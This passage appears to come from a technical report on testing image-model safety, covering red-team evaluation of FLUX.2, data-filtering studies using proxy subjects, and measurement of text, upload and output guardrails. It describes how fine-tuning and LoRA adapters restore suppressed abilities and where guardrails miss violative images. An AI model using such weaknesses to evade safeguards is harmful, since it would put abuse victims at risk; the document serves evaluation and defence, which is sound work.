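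Two features of the design probably made the gap between FLUX.2 and its rivals look larger or smaller than it is. First, models that can both generate from text and edit pictures faced both types of attack, while models with only one of these abilities faced one type. Their rates therefore come from different mixes of prompts, which could have widened or narrowed the apparent gap. Second, Black Forest Labs had trained its models in response to Cinder's earlier findings, and its rivals had no such opportunity. This favors FLUX.2, which had in effect practiced for the final test if the attacks were similar to those in the earlier rounds.

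Black Forest Labs also commissioned the study, set its focus and published the results in a post arguing that open models can be safe. Still, bias is unlikely to explain the whole result. An outside firm ran the tests, people labeled the images, and the reported differences are much larger than ordinary disagreement between labelers would produce, provided they applied the same definitions to every model. The study is good evidence that the post-training worked and that FLUX.2 is harder to misuse by prompting than several of its rivals, but weak evidence about how often the released models fail.

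The two headline figures also allow a rough inference about the rest of the training, assuming that the 77% reduction belongs to one of the five models and was measured on the same prompts as the comparison with rivals. That model ended below a tenth of the rivals' rate, so before the safety training that the 77% figure measures, its rate would already have been below 0.1 ÷ 0.23, or about 43%, of theirs. This lower rate may be due to filtering of the training data, but the earlier checkpoint may also have drawn people badly or already had some safety training.

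The violative rate counts every avoided picture as an equal success. The labelers' notes on how the model avoided each one are useful because the causes can differ. A model that ignores the request may have lost the ability to draw the concept, or may just have failed to parse the prompt. A model that crops the picture or obscures part of it has evidently responded to something in the request, and may still be able to draw what it left out. These differences help a developer decide what to change in the next round of fine-tuning. They also help the developer notice when a model has become useless for innocent requests, for instance because it discards a whole prompt over one word. Black Forest Labs used the notes to refine its fine-tuning but didn't publish how common each response was.

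After the main evaluation, Cinder tested the models again with moderation added. Black Forest Labs says these tests suggested that standard moderation could nearly eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities, though it gives no figures.

### From the test to the release decision

Based on Cinder's final tests, Black Forest Labs approved all five open-weight models, but on different terms. It released [dev] and the two 9-billion-parameter [klein] models under a non-commercial license that requires users to run filters or review images manually. The company says it may contact known deployers of [dev] at random to check compliance. It released the two 4-billion-parameter [klein] models under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. It only encourages filtering for these models, according to its model card, *FLUX.2-klein-base-4B*.

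The smallest models therefore have the fewest legal restrictions. This fits Cinder's finding that the [klein] models had the fewest vulnerabilities, but the test may not have determined the license. Black Forest Labs had already promised in its November launch announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), that [klein] would come out under Apache 2.0, and the small models did not appear until the following January. The final test may have confirmed that plan, and it may also have changed part of it, since the 9-billion-parameter versions ended up under the stricter license. Neither the model cards nor the February account gives a violative rate that would have stopped a release.

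The company compared FLUX.2 with models that were already available, an approach known as assessing marginal risk. The argument is that someone who wants to make prohibited images can already download a more vulnerable model, so a safer one adds little to what that person can do. This is reasonable to consider, because holding back FLUX.2 would not remove those models from anyone's computer.

The comparison has two drawbacks as a basis for release. It counts failures but doesn't measure how convincing each one is, and a model that rarely fails may still do more harm if its pictures are much more realistic or it is better at preserving a real person's face. The standard also depends on other companies' models, so if a rival publishes a worse one, FLUX.2 looks better without having changed. A developer can avoid the second problem by also setting an absolute limit, and publishing the actual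 failure rates would let others judge whether that limit was sensible.

### What filtering the training data achieves

Comparing checkpoints can't show the effect of filtering the training data, because every checkpoint in a run was trained on the same filtered data. Testing the filter requires training a second model from scratch without it, which would be very expensive for a large commercial model.

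Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, did this on a smaller scale. They tested a proposal from child-safety organizations to remove pictures of children from training data that contains adult sexual content, so that a model can't combine the two. They could not test the real subject, so they used a child wearing glasses as a proxy and checked whether a model trained without pictures of children could still generate one.

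They first tested how well software can find children in a large collection of images, comparing more than 20 methods that used the picture, the caption or both. The best method found 94% of the images containing children, but it also flagged 35% of the images showing only adults, so using it would remove a lot of harmless material. In a collection of billions of images, the 6% of images containing children that it missed would amount to millions.

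The researchers then applied this method to two public collections. CC3M has about 2.3 million images of many kinds, and LAION-Face has about 34 million, all with human faces. The filter removed just over a quarter of each collection. It performed worse on LAION-Face, where it found 87% of the images of children, and the researchers estimate that about 519,000 of them remained. In CC3M, at least 9,800 remained.

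For each collection, the researchers trained one model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Both models had the same design as early versions of Stable Diffusion, and they started from the same initial settings and saw their data in the same order, so it is reasonable to attribute differences between them to the filter. People recruited online rated how confident they were that each generated image showed a child wearing glasses.

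The study expresses safety as the number of attempts a user needs. If each attempt succeeds with probability $r$, the researchers report the smallest number of attempts, $Q$, that gives at least a 95% chance of one or more successes:

$$1-(1-r)^Q \geq 0.95$$

The filter clearly raised $Q$, but it stayed low. Using prompts written from a template, the researchers needed 12 attempts with the filtered CC3M model and nine with the filtered LAION-Face model. When a program refined the prompts, they needed nine and seven. Twelve attempts means that roughly 23% of images showed the proxy subject, and seven means that between 35% and 39% did. Few developers would accept such rates for a seriously harmful subject.

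The filter had a larger effect than the number of attempts suggests. Raters put the average age of the children that the filtered models drew at about 15, compared with about seven and a half for the unfiltered models. The filter apparently damaged the models' ability to draw young children much more than their ability to draw teenagers, who look more like the adults left in the data.

The filtering also had side effects. The filtered LAION-Face model was worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most pictures of playgrounds in that collection include children. Both filtered models drew older-looking women when asked for a mother. A stricter detector that removed fewer harmless images fixed some of these problems but caused others.

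These results don't transfer directly to FLUX.2, because Black Forest Labs filters out sexual material, not all pictures of children. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out pictures of children because age is easier to define than sexually explicit content, so a filter for sexual content might be less reliable than theirs. However, their models had no safety training after the main training run, whereas FLUX.2 had several rounds of it.

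The size of the models is another limitation. The researchers argue that commercial models would be easier to misuse than theirs, since a larger collection contains more images that the filter missed and a larger model generalizes better. Their model trained on more data did need fewer attempts, but that dataset, LAION-Face, consists entirely of pictures with faces, which may also have helped. A child wearing glasses is also a much simpler image than the one the filter is supposed to prevent. The proxy can show that a model may still be able to draw a subject after most pictures of it are removed from the training data, but the exact number of attempts probably applies only to the proxy.

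### After the weights are downloaded

Once a developer publishes weights, other people can change the guardrails around them or the weights themselves.

NVIDIA hosts FLUX.2 [klein] 4B behind its own guardrail, Cosmos, which runs before and after image generation. NVIDIA refers readers to Black Forest Labs for information about safeguards in the weights. Cinder's results don't measure how well Cosmos works, and NVIDIA gives no violative rate for the model and Cosmos together. NVIDIA tells developers that they need to test the model further with data from their own use when they integrate it.

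Fine-tuning creates a bigger problem for the tester, because it produces weights that nobody has tested. Many people fine-tune image models for harmless purposes, such as teaching them an art style or a product's appearance. They often use a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which is a small set of additional weights that changes a model's behavior when loaded with it. Hugging Face has listed 65 adapters for FLUX.2 [dev] and 26 fine-tuned versions of it. The same techniques can restore abilities that a developer has tried to remove.

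Cinder's evaluation did not measure how well FLUX.2 resists this. Black Forest Labs acknowledges the gap but expects its safeguards to be harder to remove than those of other models, because an abuser would need more expertise, data and computing power. That may be right, but the company has published no test of it. It also relies on sites such as Hugging Face and Civitai to take down adapters made for NCII. The gap is awkward because the company's model card recommends the base version of [klein] 4B for fine-tuning and LoRA training.

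In a study of filtered training data, Creţu and colleagues found that most of the filter's effect disappeared when they fine-tuned their filtered models on a small sample of ordinary pictures of children. The LAION-Face model then needed no more attempts than the model trained on unfiltered data, and the CC3M model needed one more. The children in the fine-tuned models' images still looked about three years older than those in the unfiltered models' images. Filtering also made no significant difference when the researchers taught the models the likeness of a particular child, although that experiment involved only three children and five raters from their own team.

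To find out whether a better detector would help, the researchers also tested what would happen if a filter missed nothing. They needed a subject that could not have been in the model's training data, and chose Sprigatito, a catlike Pokémon character that first appeared after Stable Diffusion 1.4 had finished training. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures of the character, 87 out of 100 images showed it wearing glasses, though that combination was not the subject of the fine-tuning. The name contains the Spanish word for a kitten, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the experiment with the letters scrambled and got 85 out of 100.

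The experiment shows that a model can learn a subject later even if that subject was completely absent from its training data. However, a cartoon cat is a fairly easy subject for a model that can already generate cats and cartoons, and one of the authors judged the images. Prompting and fine-tuning gave opposite results on the same model, so developers can't treat resistance to one as evidence of resistance to the other.

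Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering offers limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The claim about open-weight models is a little too strong, because fine-tuning takes some effort and knowledge, and a filter may stop people who would only ever type a prompt. But those are the least determined users, and the researchers expect people who seek CSAM to be highly motivated.

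They also propose a standard for deciding when a defense is good enough. Let $t_1$ be the time needed to alter the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one image, and $Q$ the number of attempts after the alteration. The defense succeeds against a particular attack if

$$t_1 + t_2 \times Q \geq t_{\max}$$

where $t_{\max}$ is a period so long that the attack is no longer practical. A hosted model that users can't alter has $t_1 = 0$, so its safety has to come from making $Q$ very large. With an open-weight model, an attacker can spend time on $t_1$ once and then generate as many images as desired. The researchers therefore argue that altering an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training one from scratch. In their experiments it took less than an hour.

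A developer could apply this standard to fill the gap in the FLUX.2 evaluation. Before release, it could have testers fine-tune the candidate model on a lawful proxy subject that its safety training suppresses, and measure how much data and computing time they need to restore it. Running the same test on rival models would show whether FLUX.2 is harder to alter, as Black Forest Labs expects. The test could not cover every method of fine-tuning, and a proxy might be easier or harder to restore than the real subject, but it would still be more informative than a test limited to prompts.

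Each new release will raise the question again. In October 2026, Black Forest Labs published a successor with 5.6 billion parameters. *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) describes it as available both in a fast distilled form and as a base model for fine-tuning. Its weights are new, so Cinder's results for FLUX.2 may not hold for it, even before anyone modifies those weights.

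## Testing the guardrails

A guardrail is a classifier, so testers can measure it by giving it labeled items and counting its mistakes. Some guardrails have their own documentation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a model card for the company's CSAM image classifier separately from the cards for its image products.

### Misses and false alarms

Suppose testers give a guardrail 1,000 violative images and 9,000 permitted ones, with these invented results:

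| Correct label | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Permitted | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The over-refusal rate is 180 out of 9,000, or 2%. Precision, the share of blocked items that were violative, is 900 out of 1,080, or about 83%.

Precision depends heavily on the share of images that are violative. If only one image in 1,000 is violative in real use, the same guardrail will block 900 violative images and 19,980 permitted ones in every million. Its precision falls to about 4%, even though its error rates haven't changed. High precision in a test where a tenth of the images are violative is therefore a poor guide to what share of blocks will be mistaken in real use.

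When a guardrail gives each item a score, its recall and over-refusal both depend on the threshold the developer chooses. Researchers judge the scores themselves by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen violative item scores higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If a guardrail has low recall but a high AUC, the developer may be able to fix it by moving the threshold, but this won't help much if the AUC is close to 0.5.

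### The text check

To test a text check, a red team needs prompts labeled as prohibited or permitted. A miss occurs when the check lets a prohibited prompt reach the image model. A false alarm occurs when it refuses a permitted one, such as a request for a battle scene to use in a history lesson. Testers don't need to generate images, because they are only measuring whether the check classified each prompt correctly.

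*JailbreakDiffBench*, by Jin, Weng and colleagues, compared text filters on 15,750 prompts: 10,000 harmless ones from real users and 5,750 prohibited ones, including 2,000 written to get past filters. A list of forbidden words caught 15.6% of the prohibited prompts. OpenAI's moderation model caught 43.8% and wrongly blocked only 0.1% of the harmless ones. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a filter, caught 90.8% but also flagged 54.8% of the harmless prompts, which would make a commercial product unusable. The smaller GPT-4o-mini caught 84.0% and flagged 13.8% of the harmless prompts. Ranking the filters only by the share of prohibited prompts they caught would put GPT-4o, the least usable, first. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

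Testers also need to check the labels on their prompts. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel I2P, a widely used set of supposedly harmful prompts, 36.3% turned out to be safe or irrelevant. A text check that correctly approved those prompts would have appeared to miss harmful ones.

Testing a text check on prompts alone can't show how much harm it prevents, even if the prompts are labeled correctly. A prohibited prompt that the check misses does no harm if the image model can't draw what the prompt describes, and a harmless prompt can still produce a violative image. For Images 2.0, OpenAI therefore also generated images and measured its text check on the prompts that produced violative ones.

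### The check on uploaded pictures

Testing an input-image check requires pictures like those users upload, labeled for whatever the policy depends on. For OpenAI's classifier for photographs of people, the labels would include age. If that classifier mistakes a child for an adult, the product may allow an edit that the policy prohibits, while the opposite mistake prevents an adult from editing their own photograph.

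OpenAI reported that its classifier had 97% recall and 80% precision for the 1,113 photorealistic children in the test set, which means it missed about 33 of them and wrongly labeled about 270 other pictures as children. Recall for photorealistic adults was only 77.6%, so the classifier put about 206 of the 919 adults in the wrong class. OpenAI deliberately biased the classifier toward labeling too many pictures as children, which seems the right choice for child safety. The 80% precision probably doesn't hold in ordinary use, because children made up more than a quarter of the test set.

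Hash matching needs a different test. Testers can add the fingerprint of a harmless picture to a test list and see whether the product rejects that picture. This shows whether the matching works, but not how much illegal material the real list covers.

Tests on single uploads also leave out requests that combine several pictures. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) points out that commercial moderation services are designed for one image at a time, so the pictures had to be joined into a composite to test these services on combinations.

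### The check on finished pictures

When an output check misses a violative image, the image reaches the user. A false alarm discards a permitted image and wastes the computing time used to generate it. To measure the check's recall, testers need a source of violative images.

The obvious source is the image model itself, but the safer the model, the fewer it supplies. In the test of Images 2.5, OpenAI got a safe picture from 77.0% to 79.4% of its adversarial prompts, so only about a fifth gave the output check anything to catch. The number of violative images needed, $n$, depends on the expected recall $r$ and the margin of error $m$ that testers will accept. For 95% confidence it is roughly

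$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2 \times r(1-r)}{m^2}$$

To estimate a guardrail's recall of about 95% to within two percentage points, testers need about 456 violative images. A model that violates policy on 20% of adversarial attempts will produce them in about 2,300 attempts. At a violation rate of 1%, testers need about 46,000 attempts, and that many again for each category of harm they want to measure separately.

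If getting images from the final model to test the output check takes too long, testers can get them from a less protected checkpoint, such as one saved before safety training. This is quick, but the final model's rare failures may look different from the blatant images the earlier checkpoint produces. An output check could catch nearly all the blatant images and still miss many of the failures that matter after launch.

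Testers can also use a labeled collection of images from other models. *SafeVision* (2025) describes one with 2,863 hand-labeled pictures, of which 2,213 are AI-generated. Testers can use the same images to compare several output checks and to retest after every change. But the collection's categories include alcohol and identity cards, which many image policies allow, so developers would have to relabel the images to test their own policies. The collection will also become outdated as image models improve.

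### How well classifiers do on generated pictures

Developers trained many older image classifiers on photographs, which raises the question of whether they work on generated pictures. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *UnsafeBench*, tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 labeled images, some real and some generated. The newest classifier was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The researchers scored them with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

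$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The filter that comes with Stable Diffusion scored 0.833 for sexual content in real images and 0.727 in generated ones. MultiHeaded, a classifier trained only on generated images, did better on generated images, averaging 0.73 across the categories it covered, compared with 0.49 on real ones. Generated images therefore aren't necessarily harder to classify. It matters more whether a classifier's training images resemble the ones it will classify.

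Scores also varied by type of harm, averaging close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.5 for hate, harassment and self-harm. In the hate category, GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the unsafe images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones.

More recent results show the same unevenness. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* compared three moderation systems with human labels on 1,500 generated images. OpenAI's moderation model gave these results at a threshold of 0.5:

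| Harm | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 98.2% | 30.4% | 0.92 |
| Violence and gore | 93.4% | 68.6% | 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 93.3% | 14.9% | 0.95 |
| Hate speech | 3.5% | 4.3% | 0.49 |
| Stereotypes | 5.2% | 8.2% | 0.47 |

The self-harm percentages mean that the model caught 14 of 94 images and raised one false alarm. That is poor recall, but the AUC of 0.95 means the model usually scored self-harm images higher than other images, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. The paper concludes that current systems' weaknesses persist at every threshold. This is right for stereotypes and hate speech, for which OpenAI's model has no specific category, but hard to reconcile with the model's AUCs for the other three harms.

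Recall was also low partly because the researchers counted even mildly harmful images as violative, and a developer might permit some of those. The annotators agreed less about hate speech and stereotypes than about sexual content or violence, so it would be hard for a guardrail to match human judgments of those two harms, which aren't very consistent.

Amazon's Rekognition caught 70.7% of the sexual images, more than twice as many as OpenAI's model, but with a precision of only 64.7%. Rekognition's AUC was lower (0.83 against 0.92), so its higher recall probably comes from its threshold setting. A developer choosing between them should compare their recall at the same over-refusal rate.

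Results for one guardrail can differ greatly between studies. Jin and colleagues tested image checks on 5,439 violative and 6,000 harmless generated pictures. GPT-4o caught 86.4% of the violative ones with 2.9% false alarms, Microsoft's Azure service caught 21.4%, and OpenAI's moderation model caught 4.0%. Yet in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the same OpenAI product agreed with people on 89.2% of the images. Jin and colleagues drew their prompts from a set that included disinformation and copyright, which a general moderation model may not be designed to detect. Even so, the AUC of 0.50 they measured for OpenAI's model is surprisingly low, since it ranks sexual and violent pictures well elsewhere. They may have had few such pictures, or they may have used the service incorrectly. Developers can't assume that a guardrail's recall on a published benchmark will hold for their own products.

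Some images, such as forged records or diagrams of hazardous procedures, are dangerous because of what they help people do. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested safety detectors on 500 generated images of this kind and 200 harmless images in similar formats. Five detectors built for safety work caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful images. Llama Guard 4, a detector from Meta, caught 14.6% when given only the image and 43.0% when also given the prompt. Testers therefore need to give an output check the same information it will have in the product, or they may badly misjudge it.

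### The price of refusing more

OpenAI's scores for image generation in GPT-4o, with and without the chat model's refusals, show how much another guardrail can increase refusals of permitted requests. The safe share is OpenAI's score for avoiding output that violates policy, and the served share is its score for not refusing permitted requests.

| Test material | Safe share, filters only | Safe share, with refusals | Served share, filters only | Served share, with refusals |
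|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the human red teamers' conversations, adding refusals cut violative output from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised over-refusal from 5.9% to 14.4%. For 1,000 disallowed and 1,000 permitted requests, that would mean 16 fewer violative outputs and 85 more permitted requests refused, or about five for each violative output prevented. These counts are approximate because OpenAI's scores may not be simple pass rates. One category with 25 examples scored 0.999, but a simple pass rate over 25 examples would be a multiple of 0.04.

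The tradeoff is this unfavorable partly because the filters were already catching most output that violated policy. A second guardrail improves safety only where the first one fails, but it can wrongly flag any permitted request that the first lets through.

Whether preventing one violation justifies wrongly refusing five acceptable images depends on the violation. Most people would accept that trade-off, and a much worse one, to stop a sexual image of a real person, but not to stop a slightly too bloody cartoon. An average across all harms is therefore not enough to judge the trade-off. In the human red-teaming data for erotic content, refusals lowered violative output by 0.8 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 2.8. For violent, abusive or hateful imagery, they lowered violative output by 3.8 points and raised over-refusal by 12.2.

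On the real-world scenarios, refusals changed both scores by only 0.3 points. The permitted requests in that set were probably more clearly within the policy, so the chat model had less reason to refuse them. But the set differs from ordinary use. With only the filters on, 7.1% of its results were unsafe, more than in either red-teaming set. OpenAI drew the examples from across its safety categories, so they probably included a far higher share of prohibited requests than everyday traffic does.

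An outside tester usually can't switch guardrails on and off like this and has to infer their effects from refusals. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains permitted prompts that sound dangerous, along with harmful counterparts. It tested five services running models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison is still useful. Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image filter refused 2.0% of the permitted prompts and 3.0% of the harmful ones. DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused 51.7% and 76.3%. Across services and types of harm, over-refusal and safety rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.898.

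Despite the correlation, one model can refuse more harmful prompts than another while refusing fewer permitted ones. Through OpenAI's API, DALL·E 3 refused 18.5% of the permitted prompts and 57.2% of the harmful ones. It did better on both than Google's Imagen 3, which refused 29.1% and 48.6%, and FLUX1.1 Pro, which refused 35.9% and 54.6%. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to DALL·E's more advanced text filter. They also think its stricter behavior in ChatGPT came from a stricter filtering policy.

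FLUX1.1 Pro relied on a check of finished images, which the researchers ran on its strictest setting. It refused 86.5% of the permitted prompts about violence, but only 5.1% of the harmful prompts about organizations' confidential information. Violence is easy to see in a picture, but a picture usually doesn't show that information is confidential. The model also refused a larger share of the permitted prompts about illegal activities (72.5%) than of the harmful ones (58.4%), which suggests that it was responding to something other than what made a request harmful.

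Cheng and colleagues counted every refusal of a permitted prompt as a mistake. This can slightly overstate an output check's mistakes, because a permitted prompt can produce a violative picture, which the check is right to block. People outside the company can't see blocked pictures, so they can't tell when this happens, though knowing which guardrail acted would help. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, the error message lists the stage of the block as output and the reason as sexual content. The developer had set moderation to "low" and considered the block an over-refusal, but there is no way to check without the picture.

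### Why a guardrail is quicker to change

Moving a threshold is the quickest change and requires no training. If the guardrail is a general-purpose model following written instructions, the developer can also rewrite those instructions. When Jin and colleagues added examples to GPT-4o's instructions, its false-alarm rate on text fell from 54.8% to 28.7%, while its recall fell only from 90.8% to 86.7%.

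Zhu and colleagues got a larger improvement by changing the procedure. They first asked GPT-5.4 for a single judgment under a general safety policy, and it caught 62.6% of the harmful images. They then had the same model check separately for harmful content, real potential for harm and visual features that support it, while allowing for harmless contexts. It caught 90.8%. The new procedure averaged 1.57 model calls per image instead of one, so it is somewhat slower and more expensive.

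Zhu and colleagues designed the procedure around the same five types of harm that their test images came from, so it may do less well on other types. It produced no false alarms, but with only 200 harmless images tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, a company that makes 4 billion pictures a week would wrongly block about 60 million of them. A much larger set of harmless images would be easy to collect and would give a more precise estimate.

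Changing what the image model draws takes much longer than changing a guardrail's threshold. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image models on versions of a dataset with different shares of unsafe pictures. After 100,000 training steps, a model trained without any pictures that the main classifier considered unsafe still produced unsafe images for about 15.6% of test prompts. With 9.6% unsafe data, the figure was between 25% and 26%. Each result required a separate training run. Fine-tuning a finished model is faster, but the developer then has to repeat the model-level tests. A new threshold can't damage the model's drawing ability, because it doesn't change the weights.

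A developer can also retest a guardrail quickly if it has kept a labeled set of images. Jin and colleagues measured about 0.2 seconds per image for one small classifier and 12.6 seconds for LlavaGuard, a much larger one. Checking their 11,439 images one at a time would therefore take about 38 minutes with the small classifier and 40 hours with LlavaGuard. The developer has to rerun the permitted images as well as the prohibited ones, because a hurried fix for a publicized failure is likely to block too much.

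Because guardrails are easy to change, test results also go out of date sooner. If a company uses an outside moderation service, the provider may have updated it since the last test. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* tested OpenAI's moderation service under the label "latest", which can point to a different model from one month to the next. Testers who want to repeat a measurement need to record the exact version, the threshold and any instructions.

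## How model and guardrail results combine

A violative image reaches the user only if the model makes it and every guardrail misses it. If $v$ is the model's violative rate and $m$ is the share of its violative images that the guardrails miss, the end-to-end failure rate is

$$e = v \times m$$

If a model makes a violative image on 10% of attempts and its guardrails miss 5% of those images, a violative image gets through on 0.5% of attempts. This is true by definition when both rates come from the same attempts. But testers often take the two rates from different tests, and multiplying those can give a badly wrong answer.

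### Two modes of one product

OpenAI's April 2026 card for Images 2.0 reports both model and guardrail results from the same attempts. OpenAI generated images from adversarial prompts in each of the product's two modes and used an automated grader to identify the violative ones. It then determined whether its check on prompts or its check on images would have stopped each of those. Because the images already existed, OpenAI could see what the model drew even when a check would have blocked it.

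| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violative images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violative images the guardrails missed | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| End-to-end failure rate | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With guardrails in place, the two modes fail at nearly the same rate under attack, but instant mode depends much more on its guardrails. Without them, it would fail about three times as often as thinking mode. If someone found a way to defeat both checks without changing the model's behavior, the failure rate would rise about 25-fold in instant mode and eightfold in thinking mode.

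The guardrails also did worse on thinking mode's images, missing 12.5% of them compared with 3.9% of instant mode's. If OpenAI had measured the guardrails only on instant mode and multiplied that miss rate by thinking mode's violative rate, it would have predicted a failure rate of 0.26%, less than a third of the true figure.

A likely reason is that thinking mode mostly removes the easy cases. OpenAI trained it to turn prohibited requests into permitted images. It presumably does this best when a request is blatant, and blatant requests are also the ones that guardrails catch. Per 1,000 prompts, thinking mode made about 153 fewer violative images than instant mode, but only about 0.3 fewer got past the guardrails. Another possibility is that the text check received a milder prompt that thinking mode had written. Either explanation would fit the change in recall, which fell from 77.2% to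 47.8% for the text check but only from 87.3% to 76.9% for the image check.

Thinking mode's extra safety still protects against a failure of the guardrails, which this test didn't simulate. But a developer who wants fewer violative images to reach users should train the model on the requests that its guardrails miss, because training on the rest mostly prevents images that the guardrails would block anyway.

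The two end-to-end rates are also less certain than they look, since they rest on 27 and 58 images. A simple 95% margin for the difference between them is about 0.4 percentage points either way, so one mode could be noticeably safer than the other. Thinking mode's images also carry less information than their number suggests, because OpenAI ran the same prompts repeatedly, making about 2.2 images per prompt. If $k$ is the number of images per prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results from the same prompt, $n$ images are worth roughly

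$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 6,944 images would be worth about 4,300.

### Whether guardrails miss the same images

Developers add a second guardrail to catch what the first one misses. In instant mode, the image check missed 87 of the 685 violative images (12.7%) and the text check missed 156 (22.8%). If these misses were independent, the share of images that got past both checks would be the product of the two miss rates, which is 2.9%, or about 20 images. In the test, 27 images (3.9%) got past both.

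The text check did worse on the images where OpenAI needed it most, which were those the image check missed. The text check missed 31% of these, compared with 22% of the images that the image check caught. It still helped a lot, because the image check alone would have let 87 images through instead of 27.

This is fairly thin evidence of a shared weakness. A standard chi-squared test on these counts gives a p-value just under 0.05, or just over 0.05 with the usual correction for small samples. There is almost no sign of a shared weakness in thinking mode. If the two checks' misses were independent, their miss rates of 23.1% and 52.2% would mean that both missed 12.0% of the images, or about 56, and they both missed 58.

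Some overlap in misses is likely in any test that mixes several harms, even if the guardrails are unrelated. Suppose half the violative images are sexual and half are political, and two guardrails each miss 5% of the sexual images and 20% of the political ones, with independent misses within each harm. Each guardrail misses 12.5% overall, and multiplying those rates predicts that both will miss the same image about 1.6% of the time. The actual figure is about 2.1%, because political images are harder for both. OpenAI's card doesn't divide its counts by harm, so this may explain the overlap in instant mode.

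The separate miss rates of two guardrails don't determine how often both miss the same image. With miss rates of 12.7% and 22.8%, the two could have no misses in common, or the text check could miss every image that the image check misses. The end-to-end failure rate of instant mode could therefore be anywhere from zero to 2.8%. A developer that buys one filter from a supplier and builds another itself has to run both on the same images to narrow this range, because separate test reports don't show which misses overlap.

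### When the grader is wrong

All these figures assume that the grader labeled the images correctly. The grader and the image monitor are both automated systems that apply OpenAI's content policies, so they may make the same mistakes. If both label a violative image harmless, the grader leaves it out of the count of violative images, so it is never recorded as a miss.

The grader judged 2,427 of instant mode's images to be harmless. If it was wrong about 1% of them, and the guardrails would have let those images through, there would be 24 more failures, nearly doubling the total.

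The grader can also overstate the failure rate. The 27 missed images are those that the grader labeled harmful and the guardrails did not, and some of the grader's labels may be wrong. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, the best of three automated classifiers differed from human labels on about one image in nine. OpenAI's grader is a different system and took ten judgments per image, so it may be more accurate. People could check all 85 missed images in an afternoon and a sample of the supposedly harmless ones in a few days, but the card doesn't report any such check.

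### Different protection for different harms

In its September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI divided the results by type of harm. Each adversarial prompt has one of three outcomes: the user gets a safe image, the safety stack blocks the request or the image, or the user sees a violative image. The table gives the results for Sunburst, one of two versions of the model. Its last column, calculated from OpenAI's figures, leaves out the safe images and gives the share of the remaining outcomes in which the user saw a violative image.

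| Harm | Safe image | Blocked | Violative image shown | Shown, as a share of blocked or shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 0.6% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 2.9% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 3.7% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 3.8% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 4.8% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 6.2% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 21.9% |
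| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.0% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 6.4% |

Sexual content and hate have similar final failure rates, but for different reasons. Most hate prompts produced a safe image, while nearly nine in ten sexual prompts produced no image, so the final result for sexual content depended almost entirely on the guardrails. If the guardrails had let through one more in every hundred of the requests they faced, the failure rate would have risen by as much as 0.9 percentage points for sexual content and about 0.1 for hate.

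For wrongdoing, the guardrails seem to be the weak part. Only about 13% of the prompts ended in a block or a violative image, one of the lowest shares in the table, but in more than a fifth of those cases a violative image reached the user. The overall failure rate of 1.09% doesn't show this, so a developer who saw only that figure might spend months retraining the model when the system needed a better filter for images of wrongdoing.

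The blocked and shown columns added together give only an upper limit on the model's violative rate. OpenAI counts a prompt as blocked whenever the safety stack stopped it and the user saw no image. Some of these prompts may never have reached the image model, and others may have produced harmless images that the output check blocked by mistake. The true violative rate for sexual prompts could therefore in principle be anywhere from 0.5% to 89.6%. The last column gives the lowest possible miss rate, because it assumes that every block stopped a violative image.

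The Images 2.0 card avoided this problem by judging the images themselves, so its columns don't match those of the 2.5 card. The change of method also helps explain why the two cards give different figures for Images 2.0. The Images 2.0 card reported that 22.0% of the model's instant-mode images were violative. The 2.5 card, which used Images 2.0 as a baseline, reported that 24.7% of prompts ended in a block or a violative image. Blocks of non-violative content could account for the increase.

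They can't account for the rise in violative images that got through, from 0.9% to 1.64%, because both cards count images that the grader judged violative and the guardrails missed. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the guardrails, but it doesn't say which. It also doesn't say which mode it used for the baseline.

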